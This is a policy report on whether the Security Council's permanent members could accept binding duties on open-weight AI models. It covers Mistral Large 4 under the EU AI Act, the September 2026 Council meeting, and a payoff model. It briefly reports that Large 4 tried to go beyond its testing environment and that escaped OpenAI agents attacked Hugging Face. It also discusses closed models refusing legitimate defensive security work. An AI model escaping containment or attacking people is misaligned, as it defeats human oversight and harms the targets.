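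The rule of thumb used earlier for GLM-5 gives a closer result. With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion training tokens, slightly more than the 28.5 trillion Z.ai used. The Act also counts later training, and Mistral was still training the model when it opened a preview on 6 October. Large 4 therefore probably exceeds the European threshold but stays below the 10²⁶ threshold in the illustrative licensing duty. Mistral could still contest the classification, since its model card ranks Chinese open models higher on a widely used index.

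Large 4 has probably lost the open-source exemption in any case, because its licence restricts hosting, as Moonshot's does for Kimi K3. Anyone who wants to offer Large 4 as a service must buy a commercial licence from Mistral. Mistral may have valued hosting income more than lighter paperwork, or it may have expected to lose the exemption anyway because of the model's size. Either way, the exemption that open-source advocates fought for had little influence on how Mistral released its best model.

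### What the duties changed

The clearest change is that Mistral's site now offers technical documentation for its models and summaries of their training data, but the summaries give little detail. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), the summary for one of its smallest models, names only one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes the rest in general terms. In its own *Ministral 3 3B*, the AI Accountability Lab gave the summary a C, partly because Mistral did not list the websites it had collected. In its December 2025 *Mistral Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM gave the company a score of zero on disclosing which data from its own products it had used in training.

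Mistral released Large 4 more cautiously than the Act's ordinary duties required. For about three weeks it offered only the monitored preview, which blocked malicious requests. It also gave cybersecurity companies and state authorities a less restricted version to test the model's capabilities. Stock told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, which the company had expected and prevented. Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards for that reason.

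This looks like the assessment that the code of practice asks for, but it is hard to attribute it to the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have also restricted access to their models that are most capable of hacking, and customers had asked Mistral for a model they could use in defence. Early access for security companies also helps sell the product. The law may still have made the tests more formal.

Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned. It reports that the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but nobody independent has confirmed this, and refusal rates are of little use in judging an open model. Davies reported that an American AI security company found in 2025 that two Mistral models would discuss how to make the nerve agent VX last longer in the environment. The company sells security tests, so it had an interest in an alarming result, but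 a Security Council resolution would clearly cover the kind of risk it found.

### How much France's acceptance proves

When France endorsed the AI Act in February 2024, the law barely affected Mistral, its national champion. Mistral's published models qualified for the Act's relief for open models, and their training had almost certainly used far fewer than the 10²⁵ operations that trigger the heaviest duties. Those duties fell mainly on American companies. This supports the cynical view that France accepted binding rules once they spared Mistral. Later that month Mistral launched its strongest model, the first Mistral Large, as a closed service, so the government had also been protecting a company only partly committed to openness.

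Since then, the exemption has mostly stopped covering Mistral's best model, but the company has kept publishing and has not called for the law's repeal. In its April 2026 playbook for European AI, Mistral asks the EU to define the thresholds for systemic risk, remove overlaps with other laws and create a single platform for reporting incidents. It goes further in asking that no new rule apply until the standards and guidelines for it exist, which could delay a rule for years. But Mistral presents all these requests as simplification that keeps the law's aims.

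Mistral has remained sceptical about the most severe AI risks. According to CNA, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed American executives' warnings of an existential threat as self-serving. He might call a broad limit on capabilities an attempt by closed developers to hold back open ones.

The European case is limited evidence of how France would act in the Security Council, where it can veto a resolution alone. In Brussels it could be outvoted, and once it failed to assemble a blocking group, it had to join a compromise or lose. The AI Act also excludes systems that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and French negotiators would want the same exclusion in a Council resolution if a rule might affect the armed forces' work with Mistral.

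The EU law also had two advantages that a Security Council resolution might lack. Its duties apply to everyone who sells or publishes a general-purpose model in the EU, including DeepSeek and OpenAI, so Mistral did not lose ground to foreign rivals at home. Member states can also amend the law later by majority vote, and none of them has a veto.

The case therefore shows that a producer of open models can accept binding duties to document, test and report, even once they apply to its best model. It does not show that France would accept a duty that let someone else block a release. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, and there is no public sign that it has used them to restrict a Mistral model. At the UN in September, Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), but such a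 framework could be as light as the European duties or much stricter.

### Britain as user and tester

Britain has no counterpart to Mistral. Google DeepMind is based in London and helps make Google's small open Gemma models, but its owner is American and keeps its strongest models closed. Stability AI, also in London, became known in 2022 for the open image generator Stable Diffusion, which has little relevance to weapons.

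The British government wants a larger share of the AI industry. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which it adopted in January 2025, recommended expanding public computing for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating a unit, UK Sovereign AI, to increase Britain's stake in the most advanced AI. The government later promised the unit up to £500 million. That is a small fraction of what Mistral raised in one round, and it must cover several kinds of investment and research, so it could not fund a series of leading open models. Neither programme depends on publishing weights, since a stake in a closed developer would serve the government's purpose equally well.

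British companies and researchers benefit from using open models, as others do elsewhere. The AI Security Institute studies these models closely, and its work would become more important if the Council required tests before release. Britain would lose little from this requirement and might gain influence over how states carried it out.

The evidence on Britain is thin. It consists mainly of two 2025 programmes that concern growth and set out no position on whether an international body should limit open weights. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council in September 2026 that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, which suggests sympathy for rules but doesn't commit Britain to any. The closest Britain comes to an industrial reason for a veto is its wish to attract American AI companies, but those companies mostly sell closed models.

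### Russia's dependence on other countries' weights

Russian developers publish models, but some of their best-known ones started from Chinese weights. T-Bank, an online bank, says in the documentation for its T-pro models that they are built on Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, said in early 2025 that it had used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the starting point for YandexGPT 5 Pro, although it trained the smaller open version, Lite, from scratch.

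Sber, the state-controlled bank, is the main exception. In November 2025 it published a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, with 702 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, and said it had trained the model from scratch. That month President Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that Russia could not allow itself to depend critically on foreign systems, and called for Russian language models. Officials can point to GigaChat as such a model. But the Kremlin had also instructed the government and Sber to work more closely with China on AI, so it has not ruled out Chinese technology.

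A duty to license publication would have little direct effect on Russian developers, because a Russian authority would issue the licences and the developers' models are probably well below the threshold. GigaChat 3 Ultra uses 36 billion parameters at a time, so by the same rule of thumb Sber would have needed about 460 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Russia would lose more if the duty led Beijing to refuse licences for China's strongest models. Developers such as T-Bank and Yandex would keep the weights they have but lose access to the next ones. They have few substitutes, because American export controls bar Russia from advanced chips, which makes training a large model from scratch difficult, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. Russia might still get Chinese weights privately, since it is a founding member of WAICO and Beijing has promised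 easier exports to members. But it would then rely on Beijing's goodwill instead of files anybody can download, which is the kind of dependence Putin warned against.

This reasoning rests on a few developers' statements from 2024 and 2025, and newer Russian models may rely less on Qwen. The statements are also not evidence of the Russian government's view on a licensing duty. Russia has other reasons to oppose a Western text on AI that are unrelated to its developers, including its wider conflict with the United States and Europe. A Russian veto would therefore be poor evidence that an interest in open weights was the deciding reason.

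## The Security Council's meeting on AI, September 2026

On 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders, the Security Council held a briefing on AI and international security. France convened the meeting as Council president that month, and Foreign Minister Barrot chaired it. The members had no draft resolution to consider. Their speeches are evidence of what governments object to but not of how they would vote, because a government may attack "global governance" in a speech and still accept a particular duty, or praise the UN and refuse it.

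*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls the meeting the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. An anonymous European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* gave another reason, that interacting algorithms might one day trigger a war. France's argument points towards duties, similar to those in Resolution 1540, on models that could help people make weapons. Such duties would affect open-weight developers much more than rules on military systems, which the diplomat's argument points towards.

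Four outside speakers briefed the members: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Delangue of Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek and Moonshot would speak too, but Xinhua's account of the meeting lists only these four. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, therefore made the case for them, and the Chinese companies that make many of the best ones apparently did not speak.

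### Amodei's narrow agreement

Amodei's first proposal was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted systems that would let states assess what advanced models can do and verify that others were keeping their commitments. Finally, he asked for common standards for testing models and a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents that matter to global security. He said such risks were a matter for the Council, not only for economy or technology ministries, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

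The ban would add little to Resolution 1540, which covers private groups, or to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids its member states to develop such weapons. All five permanent members voted for Resolution 1540, so they would find it awkward to reject a ban on doing the same thing with AI. The ban is therefore a sensible place to start, but agreement on it would be weak evidence that they are willing to control models.

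Verification would require much more of governments. Inspectors cannot see what people ask a downloaded model, so a system that covered open models would have to check what the models can do instead. If a model failed, governments would have to decide whether to let its developer publish it. A government could accept Amodei's ban and refuse this further step without contradicting itself.

Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to share information about threats. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. A licence to build or sell such systems would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic as much as to Moonshot. It would burden open developers more only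 if they needed separate permission to publish their weights.

### Delangue's testimony

Delangue spoke last, by video. OpenAI's escaped agents had taken about 17,600 actions against his company in July, according to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). He told the Council that his team had first tried closed models, but that their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then switched to a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had adapted.

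In security work, someone investigating an attack often has to give a model the attacker's code and ask what it does, and a hacker who wants help with the same code might ask almost the same question. In an interview quoted in ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026), Delangue said that a company under attack can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious files or flagging its account. He said open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

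Delangue's example matters to the argument about a veto, which sets industrial gain against security, because in his case the open model provided the security. A government with no open-weight industry could oppose, on security grounds, a rule that took such models away from defenders. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, could also cite an American company that was attacked by American agents, found American tools unhelpful and recovered with a Chinese one.

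But the case supports a narrower conclusion than Delangue's claim that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever" to defend itself. The closed models failed because they refused, and their providers could fix that by giving verified defenders a version that refuses less. Mistral did this for security companies before it published Large 4. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, also blamed the safeguards, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

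Verified access would work better for a large American company than for a small one in a country where the provider has no office. This fits Delangue's view that the biggest risk is "asymmetry", with powerful AI available to only a few companies and countries.

GLM-5.2's readiness to answer is also a drawback because, as CAISI found, it extends to sensitive questions about biology. That would count against the model under a resolution on biological weapons, and Delangue's experience with a cyberattack is weak evidence about whether open models help defenders in biology. He also has a commercial interest in open models, because his company, Hugging Face, runs the main site where developers publish them.

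Delangue supported some international rules. He asked for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, including compulsory sharing of full agent traces, which record each step an AI agent took. Such a rule would most burden companies that run agents on their own computers, as OpenAI did in July.

### What the permanent members said

News agencies quoted only parts of the members' speeches. A gap in the table below means that the press accounts don't mention the subject, though the speaker may have.

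| Member | Speaker | On international rules | On open models and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Rejected a global regulatory scheme; countries should make their own laws and share best practices | Wanted allies and partners to share the benefits; praised an "open, cooperative ecosystem" |
| China | Fu Cong, ambassador to the UN | Wanted stronger regulation and a widely agreed global framework, with the UN as the main channel | Called for open source; said each country may choose its own AI |
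| France | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Wanted states to write rules together within the UN and create a global governance mechanism | – |
| United Kingdom | Ed Miliband, foreign secretary | Wanted a single set of global standards, pursued through the G20 | – |
| Russia | Deputy permanent representative | Wanted states to set controls nationally, and talks between governments by consensus | – |

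Kratsios was the bluntest, saying that dialogue in the Council "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). Trump had begun calling AI "superintelligence" the day before. Kratsios mainly argued about who has the right to make law, saying that the American people's representatives would regulate AI on their behalf and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He also questioned whether international bodies were competent to regulate AI, saying "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

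There is no defense of open weights in the quoted passages. The "open, cooperative ecosystem" was to be built on each country's own infrastructure and expertise, and American companies could supply these with either closed or open models.

In press reports, Fu was the only one of the five to call for open source. In Xinhua's fuller report of his speech, he said that every country had the right to choose AI technologies, products and services based on its needs and the market, and that forcing countries to take sides would hold back smaller states and leave the world with incompatible systems. He also attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

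Chinese officials and executives had made a similar argument in July at a UN summit in Geneva, where they pitched open-source AI to ministers from countries including Pakistan, Russia and Zambia. Wang Jian, who designed Alibaba's cloud business, said there that it was very important for the rest of the world to have a choice, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. By defending that choice in the Council, Fu also defended a market in which Chinese companies do well.

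In the same speech, however, he called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, a determined fight against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and technology companies that submit to the law and public oversight. He did not commit China to a binding duty, and a framework that needs "broad consensus" lets any large government hold out. He also did not rule out restricting open models, and three weeks later China's ministries proposed export licences for the weights of its largest ones.

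Barrot said that AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age, when governments had to regulate a new technology to get the best from it and avoid the worst. They did this largely through treaties and an inspection agency that states chose to join, so the comparison doesn't commit France to supporting a binding Council resolution.

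Miliband, who did not want to leave public safety to companies, said that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). All five permanent members belong to the G20, but the G20 can't impose legal duties on them. Britain may have chosen that forum simply because it will hold the presidency.

Russia's representative agreed with Kratsios that states should decide on controls at home. He also insisted that international talks be inclusive and take place between governments. The meeting ended without an agreement or any common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

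### Industry, sovereignty and the Council's role

A member's opposition to a binding rule confirms the argument about open weights only if the objection is related to them. One way to tell is to ask whether the member would still object to a draft that exempted open models.

Kratsios's complaint that an outside body would be making law for Americans applies equally to a rule on closed models. It is weaker against a resolution like Resolution 1540, under which each state writes its own laws, but the Council would still be ordering states to write them. Russia's preference for national controls raises the same difficulty.

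Other objections concern whether the Council is the right place. Kratsios doubted the competence of such bodies, and Russia's demand for inclusive talks is hard to reconcile with binding decisions by fifteen states. China's Fu wanted the UN to lead, but he also wanted developing countries to have more say, and most of them have no seat on the Council. Beijing could support a UN rule on AI and still prefer to negotiate it in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. China also has WAICO, which Fu invited more countries to join.

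Trump made Washington's clearest industrial objection when he told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States led China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the industry's growth, according to Arab News. American companies lead mainly in closed models, so he was protecting the industry as a whole. China has a more specific interest in open models. Fu's defence of free choice and open source would apply much less to a draft that did not restrict publishing models, though he might still object to who had written it.

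Governments rarely admit in the Council that they are protecting companies, so a speech about sovereignty may conceal a commercial motive. Kratsios, for example, also accused Moonshot of copying American models to build Kimi K3. But his argument in the Council is consistent with the administration's general dislike of international regulation, which it had already expressed in the Action Plan of July 2025.

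### What the Council had heard before

China was making its argument about access before its open models succeeded worldwide. In December 2024, a month before DeepSeek published R1, Fu told the Council that China opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide, according to China Daily (2024). At the time China was better known for being cut off from advanced American chips than for supplying AI to other countries. By 2026 Fu could make the same case on behalf of countries that use Chinese models, and he added a call for open source. The wish to protect open-weight exports may therefore have strengthened China's position, but it probably didn't create it.

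At the Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023, China proposed five principles for governing the technology, according to China Daily (2023). Its ambassador warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. At the second meeting, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired in December 2024, Russia warned against rules led by the West, according to the headline summary in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. In September 2026 the United States, under a different administration, warned the Council against global governance. The US position therefore seems to depend more on who is president than the Chinese and Russian positions depend on events in the industry.

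Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, counts the meeting South Korea convened in September 2025 as the third. Several speakers raised equal access to AI. Secretary-General Guterres asked for fairer access to AI tools, computing power and training, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted shared public datasets and smaller models that need less data and computing. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that AI should be for good and for all, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

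The binding rule Guterres called for that year was a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. He also said that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons, but did not propose how to prevent this. Bengio warned the same meeting that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop, and said that states that don't trust each other would need technology to verify any agreement. No one appears to have proposed an obligation on model weights at any of the earlier meetings. The closest proposal was Bengio's 2026 call for licensing, and he is not a member of the Council.

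### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Kratsios rejected global rules in New York while his government was preparing an agreement with China. Before the Council met, the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to a Reuters report in Arab News. Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House the day after the Council met. Xi called for stronger communication and said both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

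On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the new term, but China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference hardly affects what the channel does, though it suggests that Beijing didn't want to adopt Trump's vocabulary.

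The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents. A notification channel lets each government warn the other when something has gone wrong in its own territory or companies, but it does not limit what a developer may build or publish. The deal still helps clarify the American objection, because it shows that Washington will make arrangements on AI with its main rival when the two negotiate directly and no third country has a say. The two governments might accept a similar promise to report stolen weights to each other, without France, Britain or Russia taking part, even if the United States refused to report thefts to a Council committee.

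The next exchange was due by November 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 24 November the Council held another open debate, on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change. Xinhua's report of Fu's speech there does not mention the dialogue. Fu asked states to stop terrorists and extremists from exploiting new technologies and again opposed stretching national security too far and building technological barriers. He also referred to every country's "legitimate right" to use technology for peaceful purposes. Treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons include such a right alongside their prohibitions, so the phrase would fit easily into a resolution banning the use of AI to make those weapons.

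## Which duties the permanent members could accept

None of the five permanent members has published a position on any of the five duties, so a forecast has to start from what each government already requires of its own developers and how it has treated other international rules. Here, accepting a duty includes abstaining from a vote on it, since an abstention does not block a resolution.

### What each duty would cost the five governments

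A duty to punish misuse would not burden open developers, as long as the crime covered only people who set out to make a weapon. All five permanent members voted for Resolution 1540, which already imposes most of this duty, and China's commerce ministry cited misuse by non-state actors as a reason for its October draft. Each state would write its own criminal law, so Kratsios's objection to a global regulatory scheme would have less force. The wording about helping another person might let a prosecutor charge a developer because a stranger misused its published model, but drafters could avoid this by requiring intent.

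A duty to secure unreleased weights would fall mostly on American companies, which hold the most valuable closed models and already want help against theft. Washington would probably refuse the reporting clause. The Council's committees include all its members, so news of a theft from OpenAI or Anthropic would reach Chinese and Russian diplomats within 72 hours. Beijing would have the same objection to reporting a theft of Alibaba's closed Qwen models. Without that clause, Washington and Beijing could probably accept the duty. France has already accepted it for the most advanced models through the EU's AI Act, and Britain and Russia would give up little.

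Compulsory testing would require the United States to give up its voluntary system, including the exemption for open models. The administration insisted on approving Fable 5 in June, so it seems to object less to testing than to a law it cannot waive. For China, the main issue is who does the testing. Testing by a Chinese laboratory would delay Moonshot somewhat, but giving unreleased weights to a foreign laboratory would probably require an ordinary export licence under the October draft. France already requires evaluation of its largest models, and Britain's AI Security Institute would gain influence. Russia would have to build a comparable institute or rely on someone else's.

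If states had to license the publication of model weights, the United States would have to give up the exclusion for open weights that both recent administrations kept. How much China and France would lose depends on whether their own officials could decide each case. Britain has no leading open-weight developer to protect, and Russia would mainly be risking its supply of Chinese models.

The burden of a limit on dangerous capabilities is the hardest to judge, because no government has said how much help with a weapon it would count as substantial. China has proposed a ban on exporting gain-of-function technology, which suggests it might accept a limit confined to biology. The United States would want the final say over models such as Genesis-Science-1, and Mistral's scepticism about severe risks might influence France.

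In the table, the word in brackets shows the confidence of each judgement. "High" means that the government has already accepted something similar, "medium" means that its conduct suggests one answer, and "low" means that the judgement is mostly inference.

| Duty | United States | China | France | United Kingdom | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish misuse | Likely (medium); gives up almost nothing | Likely (high); almost nothing | Likely (high); almost nothing | Likely (high); almost nothing | Likely (medium); almost nothing |
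| Secure unreleased weights | Likely without theft reports (medium); secrecy about thefts | Likely without theft reports (low); secrecy about thefts | Likely (high); nothing beyond EU law | Likely (medium); little | Unclear (low); little |
| Test before release | Unlikely (medium); voluntary review | Possible with Chinese testers (low); speed | Likely (medium); some delay for Mistral | Likely (low); little | Unclear (low); control over testing |
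| License publication | Unlikely (medium); free publication | Possible with national licences (medium); discretion over refusals | Possible with national licences (low); Mistral's freedom to publish | Possible (low); little | Unclear (low); access to Chinese weights |
| Limit dangerous capabilities | Possible if narrow (low); final say on biology models | Possible if narrow (low); some biology skills in open models | Possible if narrow (low); the same | Likely if narrow (low); little | Unclear (low); reliance on others' tests |

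China has more to lose from limits on open models than any other permanent member, but only the United States has any "unlikely" ratings. If a stake in open weights were the main cause of a veto, we would expect China to have those ratings instead.

### Kimi K3 under the five duties

Kimi K3 is a useful test of how the duties are drafted because common thresholds classify it differently. Moonshot AI lists only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters as active at a time, so training it takes less compute than its size suggests.

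| Rule | Threshold | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| American rule of January 2025, and the illustrative licensing duty | 10²⁶ operations | Below |
| EU AI Act, heaviest duties | 10²⁵ operations | Probably above |
| China's draft, by size | 2 trillion parameters | Above |
| China's draft, by ranking | Global top ten | Probably above at release |

K3's exact training compute is not public, but ChinaTalk's figure for the largest Chinese training runs suggests that it was well below 10²⁶ operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier for GLM-5, K3 would reach the European threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. It would reach 10²⁶ only after about 160 trillion, more than five times what Z.ai used for GLM-5. K3's ranking is easier to judge. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking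 of Arena, a site that compares models.

A duty to punish misuse would cover anyone who used K3 to make a weapon, whatever the model's size and whenever Moonshot released it. Evidence would be easier to collect than for a small model, because K3 is so large that most people use it through a hosting company, which can keep records. In *Kimi's Tightrope*, published in July, Webster and Xu argued that the licence also makes K3 easier to regulate, since nearly every cloud company that resells models needs a contract with Moonshot to offer it. An investigator could start with those contracts.

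The duty to secure unreleased weights would have applied to K3 only until 27 July, when Moonshot published them, so a thief who copied them on 20 July would have had them a week early.

A testing duty in force in July would have applied from the 16th, when Moonshot opened K3 to customers through its API. The British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July, so testers can do useful work between a model's launch and the publication of its weights. But they examined only hacking. A proper test for help with biological weapons would include hostile fine-tuning, which would probably require Moonshot to hand over the weights before publishing them.

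K3 would have needed a publication licence under a threshold of two trillion parameters, but not under one of 10²⁶ operations, which no Chinese model known in October had reached. China uses the parameter threshold at home, where its own officials grant the licences. In a Council resolution, however, the same threshold would apply mainly to Chinese companies, whose open models are usually larger than American ones. Beijing would therefore have good reason to prefer the operations threshold, which Washington chose in 2025.

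A limit on dangerous capabilities has no size threshold, so it would cover K3 if it gave a non-specialist substantial new help with a weapon. But a finding now would come too late to recall copies already downloaded. Regulators would also count K3 among the "existing tools" when judging the next model, unless the resolution fixed the comparison at an earlier date.

Since K3 is already public, an exclusion for published weights would probably free it from the testing and licensing duties. Limiting the exclusion to weights published before the resolution would keep Moonshot's next model subject to those duties. Without that limit, a developer could escape the licensing duty by publishing its weights, which is the act the duty was meant to control.

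Modified versions are harder to regulate. Fine-tuning K3 produces a new file, and if every such file needed a licence, a hospital might have to apply before sharing its own adaptation. If none did, someone could train dangerous skills into K3 and publish the result. The American rule allows further training on published models up to roughly the compute of the largest Chinese training runs, so a Council rule that copied this allowance would permit almost any modification of K3.

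### The competitive problem as a payoff table

Even governments that fear open models may keep allowing them, because a country that publishes one gains users while every country bears the risk. In a simple game with invented numbers, two states each decide whether to publish a strong open model or hold it back. A state that publishes alone gains 6 in users and influence. If both publish, they split the users and gain 3 each. If either publishes, both bear a risk of 4. A second, similar model adds no further risk, since an attacker needs only one.

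| Illustrative payoffs | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B 2 |
| **A publishes** | A 2, B −4 | A −1, B −1 |

If B holds back, A does better by publishing (2 instead of 0). If B publishes, A still does better by publishing (−1 instead of −4), because the danger exists anyway and A at least gains users. OpenAI made this second argument for gpt-oss. B reasons the same way, so both publish and end up at −1, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding rule could help both states out of it.

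A ban would be useful to both states only if the risk were between 3 and 6. Below 3, both would gain by publishing, and above 6, neither would want to publish first. This is one reason the evidence on biology matters so much to the diplomacy.

Now suppose that B's models lag. B gains 4 if it publishes alone, and its weaker model creates a risk of only 2. If both publish, A takes 5 of the users' value and B takes 1, while the risk is 4. Both still publish, but A ends at 1 and B at −3. A does better without a ban, so it would refuse the one B wants. China is in A's position on open models and the United States is in B's. A ban might also send some users to closed services, where American companies lead, making a ban more attractive to Washington. Yet Washington opposes such rules, so either it expects to catch up or its policy is based on something other than this competition.

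Misuse may also hurt the publisher more than its rival, for example if criminals at home adopt the model first or other governments blame its maker. If this lowers the publisher's payoff by a further 4, a state gets −2 if it publishes alone and −5 if both publish, so each holds back whatever the other does. A rule would then be easy to agree on but would change little. If the further loss is 2.5, each state would hold back if the other held back, but publish if the other published. A promise that each side could trust would then be enough for both to hold back.

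A promise is in doubt when nobody can check compliance. Suppose both states have agreed to hold back, and a state caught cheating loses 5. Cheating on a partner who complies gains 2, so the chance of discovery must be above 40 per cent to deter it. If a state is sure that its partner will cheat too, cheating gains 3, and the chance must be above 60 per cent. Open publication is easy to discover because the file is on a website. A false count of training operations, a careless safety test, or a "leak" that a government arranged is much harder to discover.

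The Council could not impose the penalty in this game on a permanent member, because that member would veto it. The other state could retaliate by publishing again. In the basic game, a state that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 1 in every later round, so after three more rounds it is worse off than if it had complied. Chinese companies release new models every few months, so three rounds might take about a year. Retaliation would work less well against a state with a lasting lead, because it would be content for both states to publish.

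The game treats each country as a single decision-maker with only two choices, although companies make most release decisions. It also leaves out the benefits that open models bring to defenders and to users in other countries. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of one laboratory's decision, compares four release policies, including access for selected defenders followed by public release at a set time. It gives each kind of user a separate delay between getting a file and using it effectively, because a model can find a software flaw without being able to repair it on thousands of machines. It does not cover competition between rivals, which it leaves for future work. If defenders need the extra weeks more than attackers do, two states might agree on a delay even if neither would accept a ban.

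### Other reasons for a veto

The governments themselves give sovereignty as their explanation. Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Indian Express, and Kratsios repeated the point in the Council. Russia also said it wanted national controls, but in November it promoted its own UN text. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the Assembly's Second Committee adopted the Russian draft on AI and development by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

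The Russian draft would widen developing countries' access to AI and oppose its monopolisation by a few companies and states. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian deputy ambassador, said Western governments objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology. The wording suits Russia, whose developers build on Chinese weights. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as Council decisions can, so Russia gave up no control over its own policy by proposing one. The vote is therefore consistent with Russia wanting both access to AI and sovereignty, and it does not show which matters more to Moscow.

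The difficulty of verification is a weaker explanation for the American position. If Washington mainly feared rules it could not check, it would prefer a rule on publication, which anyone can see, to a rule on the security of private data centres. Its January 2025 rule instead controlled closed weights and left publication free. Verification may matter more to a government asked to open its companies to foreign inspectors, as Beijing would be under some versions of the testing duty.

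Military use of AI explains much of the United States' and Russia's positions. In October 2026 the General Assembly voted 163 to five for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, with both countries opposed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* records similar opposition from both in late 2025. At a conference in Geneva in November, the United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines, and Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. France was among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

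The United States and Russia resisted even though open-weight companies had little at stake in any of these votes, and they might well resist a binding rule on weights for the same reasons. China was not among the five that voted against, so military concerns are less likely to explain a Chinese veto. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would concern non-state actors and could explicitly exempt armed forces, as the Russian draft does. Any remaining objection from the United States or Russia would then not be about military use.

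Governments may also doubt that the Council should make law for all states, and the record of Resolution 1540 gives them some grounds. The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025) describes a debate in which members praised the committee that oversees the resolution but could not agree on its programme of work or fill its vacant expert posts. They also disagreed about export controls and the peaceful use of technology. Eight states had still not submitted a first report 21 years after the Council adopted the resolution. A committee that kept a list of dangerous AI models would face the same disputes about a technology that changes much faster.

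Doubts about the Council's competence would count against some duties more than others. Unlike criminal law, a compute threshold or a list of forbidden capabilities needs a committee to update it every few months. A member that sincerely held such doubts could accept the duty to punish misuse and oppose the other four.

### When industry wants the controls

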